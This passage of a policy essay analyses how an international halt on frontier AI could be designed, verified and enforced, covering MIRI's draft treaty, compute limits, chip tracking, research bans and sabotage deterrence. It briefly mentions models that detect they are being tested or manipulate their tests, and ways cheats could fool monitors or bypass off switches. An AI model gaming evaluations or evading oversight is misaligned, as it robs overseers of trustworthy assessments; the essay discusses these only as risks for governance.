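Some methods improve both safety and performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that models that write out their reasoning perform better and are easier to oversee. "Scalable oversight" means supervising AI that is more capable than people, but Ren and colleagues note that researchers have used the label for methods that mainly improved performance in mathematics.

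Safer designs may contribute more to dangerous systems by making them controllable enough to use than by raising their test scores. A company can make little use of a system it cannot control, whether in its products or its research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) therefore suggests that the difficulty of making AI safe may itself hold back capability. A method that made a powerful system obey its owner most of the time would remove this obstacle. The company could then use the system for AI research, even if nobody knew how it would behave in rare situations.

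### Keeping the chips and the staff

A halt that permits safer designs also lets a company keep much of what it would need to break the halt. For example, the company with 100,000 chips that planned an 87-day training run could spend the halt selling medical and engineering tools. It would keep its data centres, its engineers and an income, and could resume the original plan as soon as the halt ended or it decided to cheat.

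Sales of the permitted products might also pay for more chips. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do with it. At that rate, the company would own the equivalent of 1.6 million chips after two years and could finish the same run in less than a week. This growth is one reason partial restraint achieves little in the model. If companies halve the share of computing power they devote to making AI more capable, from 50% to 25%, they reach the most advanced systems in 22 months instead of 18.

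An agreement that permits tools also gives each company a reason to insist that its product is only a tool. Developers can turn a tool into an agent with a short program, so a claim that is true at first may later become false. A complete ban on large training runs would be simpler to describe and check, but fewer parties would sign it, so negotiators may have to accept a vaguer rule to get any agreement.

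### Trusting one's own design

A safer design may reassure only its owner. Suppose two players each believe that their own system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and that their rival's has a 50% chance. If the rival halts, each player expects a payoff of 0.9 from racing and 0.6 from halting. If the rival races, each expects about 0.23 from racing and 0.1 from halting. Each player therefore races whatever the other does, though each would sign an agreement that stopped only its rival.

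This is worse than a shared mistake about the danger, because each side also has reason to think that the other will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when a firm suspects this of its rival. If trust is low, both firms continue until disaster strikes. If it is moderate, they may stop at once or never. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection does not always help, because with moderate trust it can tempt each firm to wait until it sees the other stop, and an agreement to stop at once then fails.

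Safety research could make an agreement easier if both sides believed its results. The reader who doubted that developers were holding back also argued that much technical safety work gives people a shared understanding of the danger. That matters because the developer least worried about a disaster is the most likely to go ahead. Two governments that tested the same design together might still disagree about how dangerous it was, but probably less than if each relied only on its own scientists. Such research could support a halt even where risk compensation is strong.

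### When a safer design helps

A safer design is most likely to help a halt if it makes permitted systems more useful without making forbidden ones look safe. In the two-player example, suppose a design cuts the chances of disaster from racing to 20% and 30% while providing benefits that people can enjoy during a halt. A joint halt can survive only if those benefits raise its value from 0.6 to more than 0.8. A design with a large performance penalty would probably fall short. Even at 0.85, the players would need far more trust in each other than they needed before the design existed. If the design provided the same benefits but left racing as dangerous as ever, they would need less trust than before.

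Even a more valuable halt may fail if a player who breaks it can keep the safer systems or turn them into the agents it forbids. But a cheat who lacks safety knowledge may harm everyone. *Information in risky technology races* recommends sharing such knowledge with the leader of a race if the losers could still cause a disaster. A halt might therefore limit access to the safer systems but let safety methods spread, although this would make cheating somewhat less frightening.

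Whether a safer design helps also depends heavily on how likely a halt was without it. Suppose a design provides no extra benefits during a halt and makes racing just safe enough to rule out a halt. If the chance of a halt without the design was above the value in the table, the players would have been better off without it.

| Chance of disaster with one or two racers | Value to each player if both race | Design lowers the players' expected value if a halt was likelier than | Design makes disaster likelier if a halt was likelier than |
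|---|---|---|---|
| 39% or 49% | 0.26 | 14% | 18% |
| 20% or 30% | 0.35 | 38% | 50% |
| 5% or 10% | 0.45 | 63% | 83% |

The smallest improvement is the most likely to do harm, because it ends the chance of a halt and leaves the race almost as dangerous as before. Someone who gives a halt a 25% chance should welcome a design that cuts the dangers to 20% and 30%, but not one that only cuts them to 39% and 49%. People who think that no halt was ever possible should welcome even the smallest improvement. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, for example, the size of a shared disaster doesn't affect whether players race, so a safer design can't make them more likely to race.

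## How a halt would be defined and checked

If two rivals would each halt on the condition that the other did, they need rules that both can check. The most detailed set is in MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, which would limit how much compute developers can use to train a model, where owners can keep their chips, and what researchers can study. MIRI describes many of the draft's numbers as guesses that need further study.

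### Who would run the agreement

An Executive Council would set policy. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it would act only when both agreed. Either country could therefore block a proposal to tighten or loosen a rule. Other states could join the agreement, and the council could later admit some of them as members.

A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, such as registering chips and reviewing training runs, and would pass everything it learned to both governments. Its director-general could change a limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its political status complicates any treaty, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does at its nuclear facilities.

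### What developers could train

The draft sorts training runs by compute, with a lower limit for further training of a model that already exists.

| Compute used | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval | Forbidden |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | Forbidden |

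A training run that needs approval could not start until US and Chinese inspectors were both on site and had agreed in writing. They would see all the code and data. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, so nobody could invent a better method and use it to get a much more capable model out of the permitted compute. The technical body could also ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the copies showed worrying abilities.

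Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit training compute instead, and set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute would be dangerous. Training DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of August 2025, took about three times the limit. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is more than 900 times the limit.

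People could keep using existing AI systems, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The technical body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. Some exempt projects could exceed the limit under supervision. Developing the safer designs that make a halt more attractive would therefore depend heavily on how generously the body granted exemptions.

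### Where owners could keep their chips

Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre, but would still own the chips and could use them remotely.

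Countries would have 120 days to give the technical body a register of their clusters, and would update it at least every 90 days. Countries would also give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until the technical body certified their destruction. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

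The 16-chip limit is based on how long a cluster needs to complete a forbidden run. The times below assume efficient training on H100s, and the last column gives the draft's timetable for finding every cluster above each size.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for finding larger clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
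| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The timetable allows two years to find the smallest clusters, although the agreement requires a full register within 120 days. Medium-sized clusters are the greater worry. Scher and colleagues think that finding 10,000 chips in one place is probably easy, are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in 12 days. However, it would need about 30 years to match the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra, so it could not soon reach the current frontier without much better methods.

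### What researchers could study

The draft restricts four kinds of research: better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across scattered sites, advances in making AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. The technical body would decide which projects to monitor and which to prohibit. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

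Scher and colleagues consider these limits necessary because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, climate models or robots for specific tasks, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. That condition could be hard to apply, because a method that helps a medical model learn from fewer scans might also help a general model learn from less text.

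### Three projects under the rules

Suppose a hospital trains a model to find tumours on scans, using eight H100s for a day. This takes about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the monitoring threshold, and eight chips are too few to need registering. The hospital does not have to tell anyone. A larger version that runs on 64 chips for 10 days takes about 5 × 10²² FLOP. For this one, the hospital must use a declared facility and wait for inspectors to review the code and data. The technical body could presume that medical projects deserve approval, but its staff would still have supervised access to the scans.

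A software company might want to train a downloaded model further to make it better at programming. If the training takes 5 × 10²² FLOP, the company can apply for approval, though inspectors may refuse. If it takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the draft forbids it, even though the company could apply to train a new model from scratch with the same compute. The stricter limit on further training makes sense because the downloaded model may already contain the results of a far larger run. The limits apply to each run separately, so negotiators would also need a rule for adding up several runs on the same model.

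Finally, the company with 100,000 chips cannot start its planned frontier run, which would take 300 times the limit. Its self-directed AI researcher would probably also break the research rules. The company may sell access to its existing models only while inspectors monitor the chips. If the inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the company must switch them off.

### What changed after the 2023 draft

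Two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would require states to regulate developers above 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins, and to ban human-level AI regardless of how much compute it used.

Miotti's draft forbids people to develop, possess or use systems above the upper limit, so the software company could not keep its downloaded model if the original training had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit and released the weights of many. Scher and colleagues saw no feasible way to stop people from using these models, so their draft restricts further training instead.

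Miotti's draft has countries report their own hardware and leaves outside investigators and an international agency to later negotiations. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips, so their draft specifies the register, the inspectors and the council in advance. Miotti's draft doesn't limit research and relies on a yearly conference to adjust the compute limit as methods improve, whereas Scher and colleagues' draft is meant to stop methods from improving.

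The newer draft is more realistic about existing models and distrustful governments, but this makes it much more intrusive. Miotti's draft would be easier to sign because it postpones the decision about who may inspect what.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors have to confirm that known data centres do only what their owners declare, and that nobody has a hidden one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Ideally, each layer could reveal a violation without the others, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

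Baker and colleagues designed the layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s training for two months perform about 10²⁵ calculations, 10 times MIRI's limit. To prevent smaller violations, governments would depend more on finding every cluster.

New chips are the easiest to find, because few factories can make them and their large, fast memory makes them recognisable. Older chips are harder to find, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Authorities could compare sales records with the register, interview the technicians who build data centres and investigate the black market. None of this requires new technology, although the two countries would have to share commercial records that they now keep private.

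Intelligence agencies can already find large data centres. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the waste heat and the power lines. A government could disguise a data centre as another site that uses a lot of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit such sites.

### Checking what the chips do

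Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to learn what the chips are doing without copying the owner's secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, describe a method that uses a data centre which both countries build and guard together:

1. A device in the owner's data centre calculates a short code from the data that the chips process. Any change to the data would change the code.
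2. The other country receives the code, while the owner keeps the data.
3. The owner later sends the data in encrypted form to the shared data centre.
4. Computers there recalculate the code to confirm that the data are the same, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

In this way, the American government could learn that a Chinese company had trained no model above the limit, without seeing the company's code or data. The method works only if every chip in the building passes its data through such a device and nobody has tampered with the device, so inspectors would have to examine the equipment first and keep watching it afterwards.

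Power meters are a simpler check. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ calculations in a month. Inspectors use its power consumption to estimate how many it performed, and compare the estimate with the work the owner declared. An error of 4% could be up to about 10²⁴ calculations, which is enough to hide an entire forbidden run. Meters would have to be very accurate, or inspectors would have to combine them with other checks, such as rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the same results.

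Inspectors could also make large-scale training impractical by allowing only slow cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so a company with slow cables could still serve its customers but could not train a new frontier model. This approach is cheap and needs little new technology. It would stop working if researchers found ways to train with less communication between chips, which is one reason the draft restricts such research.

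### How soon the devices could be ready

Harack and colleagues conclude that countries cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Verification devices outside the chips might take several months to design, build and install. New features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the existing stock. China might also fear that an American chip contained a hidden means of spying, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

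Some leading chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which protects data during processing and can prove which program the chip is running. With this feature, checks might start sooner. However, Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around both the chip features and the outside devices until engineers solve a long list of problems. Harack and colleagues also want more research into whether confidential computing can withstand very sophisticated attacks.

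These assessments are not fully independent. Aaron Scher, lead author of MIRI's draft, contributed to the Oxford report, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues. The researchers agree that the equipment is not ready, which is notable because most of them want it to succeed.

A country could still join a halt before the devices exist. Under MIRI's draft, human inspectors would stay at the data centres, and owners would switch off any chips that the inspectors could not check. This would make an early halt more expensive, since some chips that could have run medical tools or chatbots would sit idle.

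Military data centres are particularly hard to inspect because inspections that reassure a rival can also expose a country's secrets. The draft would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. But a government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to call its data centre sensitive. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that unequal treatment might look unfair.

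### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

Human inspectors could begin checking sooner than devices could. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, is an obvious model. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the agency's methods could apply to AI. But a forbidden program is much harder to recognise than a reactor, so AI inspectors would need technical help as well as access.

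Under MIRI's draft, a country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and each country could face up to 20 inspections a year. But the Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. This is a serious weakness in an agreement designed for two rivals. Scher and colleagues based the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the host no right to refuse. No country has yet requested a challenge inspection under that convention, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

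Whistleblowers could report sites that satellites miss. The draft would protect them from retaliation and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher also suggests paying them, as the American securities regulator does. It gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. It is therefore more likely to expose a project with hundreds of engineers than a small team of loyal officials, which may have no potential informants.

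Interviews have a similar limit, because some people lie well. Lie detectors would add little, since scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, trace money and recruit informants without anyone's permission. But they have reason to hide how they learned something, which makes it hard to convince other countries that a rival has cheated.

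Governments have several usable tools, but they need the political will to combine them. An earlier MIRI survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), assumes that leaders are firmly committed to cooperation. So far the United States and China have agreed on much less. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Researchers from both countries have started to work together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., November 2026) explores what the two governments could check and where the limits lie.

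### Why research is harder to check than chips

A ban on research is harder to check because research can leave little for an inspector to find. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of the methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. That is less than half the size at which MIRI's draft would require a cluster to be registered, and Scher knows of no way to find all clusters this small.

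Inspectors can count chips without understanding AI, but they have to read and understand code and experimental results to decide whether a project improves general training methods or only a medical product. Even the researchers may not know in advance which it will do, because a project with a harmless aim can produce a broadly useful method.

A cheat would still have to test new methods on more chips, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Someone who discovered a new method in secret would probably also want to use it on a large cluster, where inspectors could notice that it was unfamiliar. Scher considers such reviews especially valuable, although they can't detect a method used only on hidden chips.

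The number of people to watch is also fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and tens of thousands of people might be able to contribute to frontier research. Most would probably obey the law. Scher guesses that a credible ban would reduce frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

AI systems that do research would make a halt harder to check in some ways and easier in others. Copying a program is easier than recruiting an expert, and a secret project that needed few people would have few potential whistleblowers. But inspectors could monitor these systems all day without invading anyone's privacy. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of this research by the time an agreement takes effect, and regards hidden data centres as the most difficult challenge.

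### Twenty-eight ways to check research

Scher lists 28 measures. Eight are for finding secret projects, 12 are for monitoring declared organisations such as OpenAI, and five are for checking what known chips do. The other three are for preventing the development or spread of dangerous models and methods. Scher says five of the 28, including public warnings from national leaders, are not verification in the usual sense.

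Whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could start quickly. Signed statements from several employees that their organisation is doing no forbidden research could also be introduced quickly, but these would not stop a determined cheat. Resident auditors have a precedent in the United States, where the nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

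For declared organisations, Scher favours automated review, in which an AI system would read a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it seemed to contain forbidden research. The company would keep its commercial secrets, and people would look at the code only after a warning. However, inspectors would have to check that the company had submitted all its code and had not found a way to fool the AI. The halt would also depend partly on the reviewing AI being trustworthy, even though the reason for the halt is that nobody can guarantee how advanced AI will behave.

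### What this would cost in privacy and freedom

Some of these measures would intrude deeply on researchers' lives. Governments might interview scientists, track where they worked and install monitoring software on their computers. Scientists in sensitive fields might have to register their plans before starting and submit their results before publishing. The strictest version would confine them to secure offices without their own phones.

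The harm would extend beyond the people under surveillance. A student might avoid a legal topic because it was close to a forbidden one, and a review board might delay a medical discovery because it relied on a new training method. In the United States, a ban on publication could conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979, the government went to court to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

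Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. This danger is greatest in countries where courts and newspapers cannot restrain the authorities, and an agreement that included China would have to operate in such a country. Scher and colleagues call restricting research controversial and "normally a bad idea", but argue that an uncontrolled race could concentrate far more power, because a handful of people might end up in charge of a superintelligence.

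That reply is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon and sees no milder way to prevent it. To everyone else, the research limits are the least attractive part of the draft, because they are the most intrusive and have the weakest checks. The case for them is also stronger if a halt has to last many years, because improved methods would gradually make a limit on compute less effective. Governments could begin with automated checks and protection for whistleblowers, which intrude the least, and add stronger powers only if those failed.

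### Compute, capability or design

Negotiators could also write rules that restrict a system's capabilities or design. A capability rule might forbid any model that scores above an agreed level on tests of AI research, and a design rule might forbid autonomous general agents. Inspectors would need to examine different things for each kind of rule.

| Rule | What an inspector could observe | What an inspector could miss |
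|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Chips, power use, running time and training records | Hidden chips, or a small run with much better methods |
| No model above an agreed test score | The answers and actions of a model during tests | Abilities that the tests do not bring out, or a model that nobody submits |
| No autonomous general agents | Training tasks, the code around a model, its tools and permissions, and records of its actions | The same model running with different code elsewhere |

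The compute rule is the only one of the three that inspectors could apply before training starts, using little more than the size of the cluster and the planned running time. But compute does not measure danger. The rule might prohibit a large model that only forecasts the weather and allow a smaller one that helps people design pathogens.

A capability rule targets what people fear more directly, but testers can't apply it until there is a model to test. The company with 100,000 chips could complete much of its training run before anyone found that the model was too capable, and by then someone might have stolen it. Frequent tests during training would reduce this risk but not remove it, because nobody can yet establish the full extent of a model's abilities, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested. Governments would also want to keep some test questions secret, so that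 developers could not train their models to pass.

A design rule would let people keep many useful systems. An inspector at a declared company could check whether its software needed a person's approval before it made a payment or ran a program. But the parties would have to agree on how many steps a system could take alone before it counted as autonomous, and how many kinds of work it could do before it counted as general. Inspectors would also have to check whether customers were turning the model into an agent, and they could not do this once people had downloaded the weights.

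Negotiators can combine the rules. Scher's example is a model whose training data contain no more than 5% computer code and that also scores below a limit on tests of AI research. MIRI's draft relies mainly on compute limits, uses tests to decide whether those limits need to change, and makes exceptions for particular purposes. Even perfect compliance would not prove that the limits were set correctly. Baker and colleagues treat that as a separate question, which inspectors cannot answer.

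The choice of rule also affects the safer designs that a halt is meant to allow. A compute limit would treat a large Scientist AI, which only makes predictions, the same as an agent trained with equal compute. The technical body could exempt the Scientist AI, but inspectors would then still have to check its design to confirm that its developer had not given it goals or connected it to tools.

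## Cheating, countries outside the agreement, and how a halt ends

Once a forbidden training run is found, other countries still have to respond in time to stop it, and the harm to the cheater has to outweigh what it expected to gain.

### When cheating pays

A country has reason to keep an agreement if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds its expected gain from cheating. In the two-player example with a 20% chance of disaster from a lone racer, a joint halt is worth 0.6 to each player and racing alone is worth 0.8, so a cheater expects to gain 0.2. If others have a 25% chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8, which is the full value the cheater expected from racing.

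This assumes that the cheater keeps what it has built. If others can catch cheating early enough to end the project, the cheater gains only when it isn't caught, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter cheating.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the cheater keeps what it built | Penalty needed if detection ends the project |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.05 |

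How early the others must act depends on the breakout time, which Scher and colleagues define as the time between starting to build a superintelligence and succeeding. Nobody knows how long that would be, but the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra gives a rough sense of scale. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would take decades to supply that much compute. A country that threw the inspectors out of a data centre with 100,000 H100s would need only about 109 days, though everyone would know from the first day. Better training methods would shorten both times.

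Destroying the world's AI chips would lengthen the breakout time, because a cheater would first have to build a chip industry, which is slow and hard to hide. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would justify losing the chips' other uses. Their draft instead lets the Executive Council cap yearly production, so that no country can stockpile enough chips for a quick breakout.

Nuclear deterrence needs less warning than deterring a cheater in AI development, because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for how large the prize must be to make a nuclear first strike worthwhile. Ignoring the fixed cost of attacking, the prize must exceed (1 − π)*D*/π, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal and *D* is the damage from retaliation. If *D* is 100 and π is 10%, the prize must exceed 900. In the paper's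 model of an AI race, the winner dominates everyone else and faces no retaliation, so any penalty has to come before the cheater succeeds.

### Export bans, sanctions and off switches

MIRI's draft forbids members to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. For trade between members, it is also more cautious about the machines than about the chips. Chips last only a few years, but a country that joined, built up its industry and then left could keep making them long afterward.

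Export bans don't affect chips a cheater already owns. Sanctions could add to the penalty, but a government that expects superintelligence to make it rich may be willing to wait them out. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a good reputation is worth most if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with those without it, and nobody knows whether they would. The effect of sanctions is uncertain for the same reason.

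A shared off switch would work much faster. In one version, each country holds a digital key that the others' chips need, and can stop those chips by withholding it. MIRI's draft would give the power to disable chips to the Executive Council. But the council acts only when the United States and China agree, so neither country could use that power against the other. Scher and colleagues also expect current technology to have flaws that would let owners bypass remote controls.

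| Tool | Time needed to stop a training run | Main cost to the countries that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Export ban | Years, since existing chips keep working | Lost chip sales |
| Sanctions | Uncertain, since the cheater has to give in | Lost trade |
| Shared off switch | Seconds, if it works | Others can switch off their chips too |
| Attack on data centres | Hours or days | Risk of war |

Finke assumes that no working off switch exists. In that case, a great power would have little to lose by cheating except its reputation.

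### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now Meta's AI chief) proposed that rivals deter each other by threatening sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect that any major power would act if a rival were building an AI that could dominate it.

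The proposal is meant to make that reaction more predictable. Each country says roughly which AI projects it would not tolerate. If a rival starts one anyway, the country first tries covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. It can then move to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. Countries would also avoid hardening their data centres against attack, so that the threat stays believable.

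*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the idea against its critics. The paper's main example of a red line, meaning a development that would provoke sabotage, is a very large number of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human involvement.

Critics doubt that a rival could recognise this line. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a missile launch is unmistakable, but a company can automate its research a little at a time, and no single step may seem to justify an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that fully automated research might lead to superintelligence too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. They also think vague lines can work. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear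 response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid to test this. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a blackout is far easier to notice than a company automating its research.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary published by AI Frontiers, argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal suggests. MIRI also finds the proposal circular, because countries would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes every race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. That is true, but governments would still need a way to know when to strike.

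Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a corrupted model, rebuild a data centre or spread the work over many sites. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept advancing, only more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that protecting them would itself slow a project down. Their reply holds only while frontier training needs such large sites. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects did become resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only way left to stop them, which would be dangerously unstable.

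An attack might also start a nuclear war. In 2018, the American government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney think that China might rather risk American dominance than test that threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AIs were visibly and rapidly improving themselves, and recall that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly suggests that a government might accept the risk of nuclear war if it thought the country's survival was at stake. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race itself, and that clear warnings would reduce it.

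Even successful sabotage may not deter a country from racing to build advanced AI. A country that loses its project ends up about where it would have been if it had stopped voluntarily, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would also have wasted money on defences and revealed its intentions. But MIRI argues that when the winner might gain permanent world dominance, only threats against a country's wider economy or armed forces would be enough to deter it, and those are the threats most likely to lead to war.

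MAIM is more convincing as a prediction that rivals would interfere with each other than as a way to sustain a halt for years. MIRI would keep the threat of force but apply it at a much earlier stage, to chip factories and large clusters, which outsiders can see. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that members of a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

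Two proposals from the research organisation RAND rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the United States better able to withstand whatever a rival's AI can do, and would not restrict the pace of AI. Such resilience would also help a halt, because a country that cheated would gain less from its lead if others could withstand it.

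### Sharing the power to deter

A 2026 proposal would extend deterrence from two rivals to many states. An international body would gather most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure sites far from cities. The body could punish a member by cutting off its access to advanced models and, for the worst offences, to computing power in general.

The member states could enforce the agreement themselves if someone captured the body or it refused to act. A minority of them, perhaps 30%, could vote to switch off chips, so the other members could not protect a dangerous project. As a last resort, a single state could attack a site with missiles.

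This removes the veto that would protect the United States and China under MIRI's draft, but it also makes false alarms more likely and blackmail easier. Six members could switch off the chips to win a trade dispute, and the more governments are prepared to launch missiles, the more likely it is that one will misread the evidence. Under the proposal, France, Britain and other European countries would take the lead, partly by building a coalition and announcing loosely defined thresholds for intervention in advance. Its author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

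### A pact between governments that distrust each other

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two countries could make a pact without trusting each other. Wagman writes that they will not soon agree on privacy, censorship or the military use of AI, but neither benefits from losing control of a system or making catastrophic attacks easier.

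She would have them negotiate when to brake instead of how fast to go. They would first agree on warning signs, such as:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in computing power
- development methods that make AI systems much harder for people to monitor

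If these signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than the safeguards against it, each country would slow or pause development steps chosen in advance. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Cheating only has to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences bad enough, that countries do better by keeping the pact, which is the deterrence condition.

Governments that reject a fixed compute limit might accept such a pact, since it would require little of them until the signs appear. But growth in computing power is the only sign visible from outside a company. Independent evaluators could watch for the others, and Amodei has proposed placing some inside AI companies. As Wagman notes, the Chinese government could not know from this alone whether an American company was continuing in secret. Each government would need access to the findings of evaluators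 in the other country and a reason to believe them.

### Countries that stay outside

If the United States and China both joined, a holdout would struggle to get enough chips. About 18% of the world's AI compute has gone to other countries since 2022, and many of those would probably join too. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to follow the two powers. Finke considers a less favourable case, in which China and the members of NATO sign but some countries with a smaller capacity to develop frontier AI do not. Countries outside that group include India, Japan and Russia.

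A country outside the agreement could buy electricity and hire engineers, but it would struggle to replace its chips. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need. An export ban would therefore become more effective as the country's existing chips wore out. It would be much less effective against China, which already makes some AI chips.

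Members could also offer benefits. Under MIRI's draft, countries that join may make and own chips without fear that other members will take action against them. Outsiders may rent chips in member countries under the same monitoring as everyone else, but members could withdraw this access from a country that refused to join.

A holdout could start with a model that anyone can already download and that is only a few months behind the best public closed ones. No export ban can recall the copies. With 1,000 H100s, a holdout could give such a model 10²³ FLOP of further training, the most that MIRI's draft allows anyone, in about 28 hours. It could also turn the model into an agent without further training. But it would need many more chips or much better methods to move far beyond the model it downloaded. Controlling the chip supply can therefore limit how far a holdout advances, but countries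 would still need defences against the misuse of existing models.

### When to lift the limits

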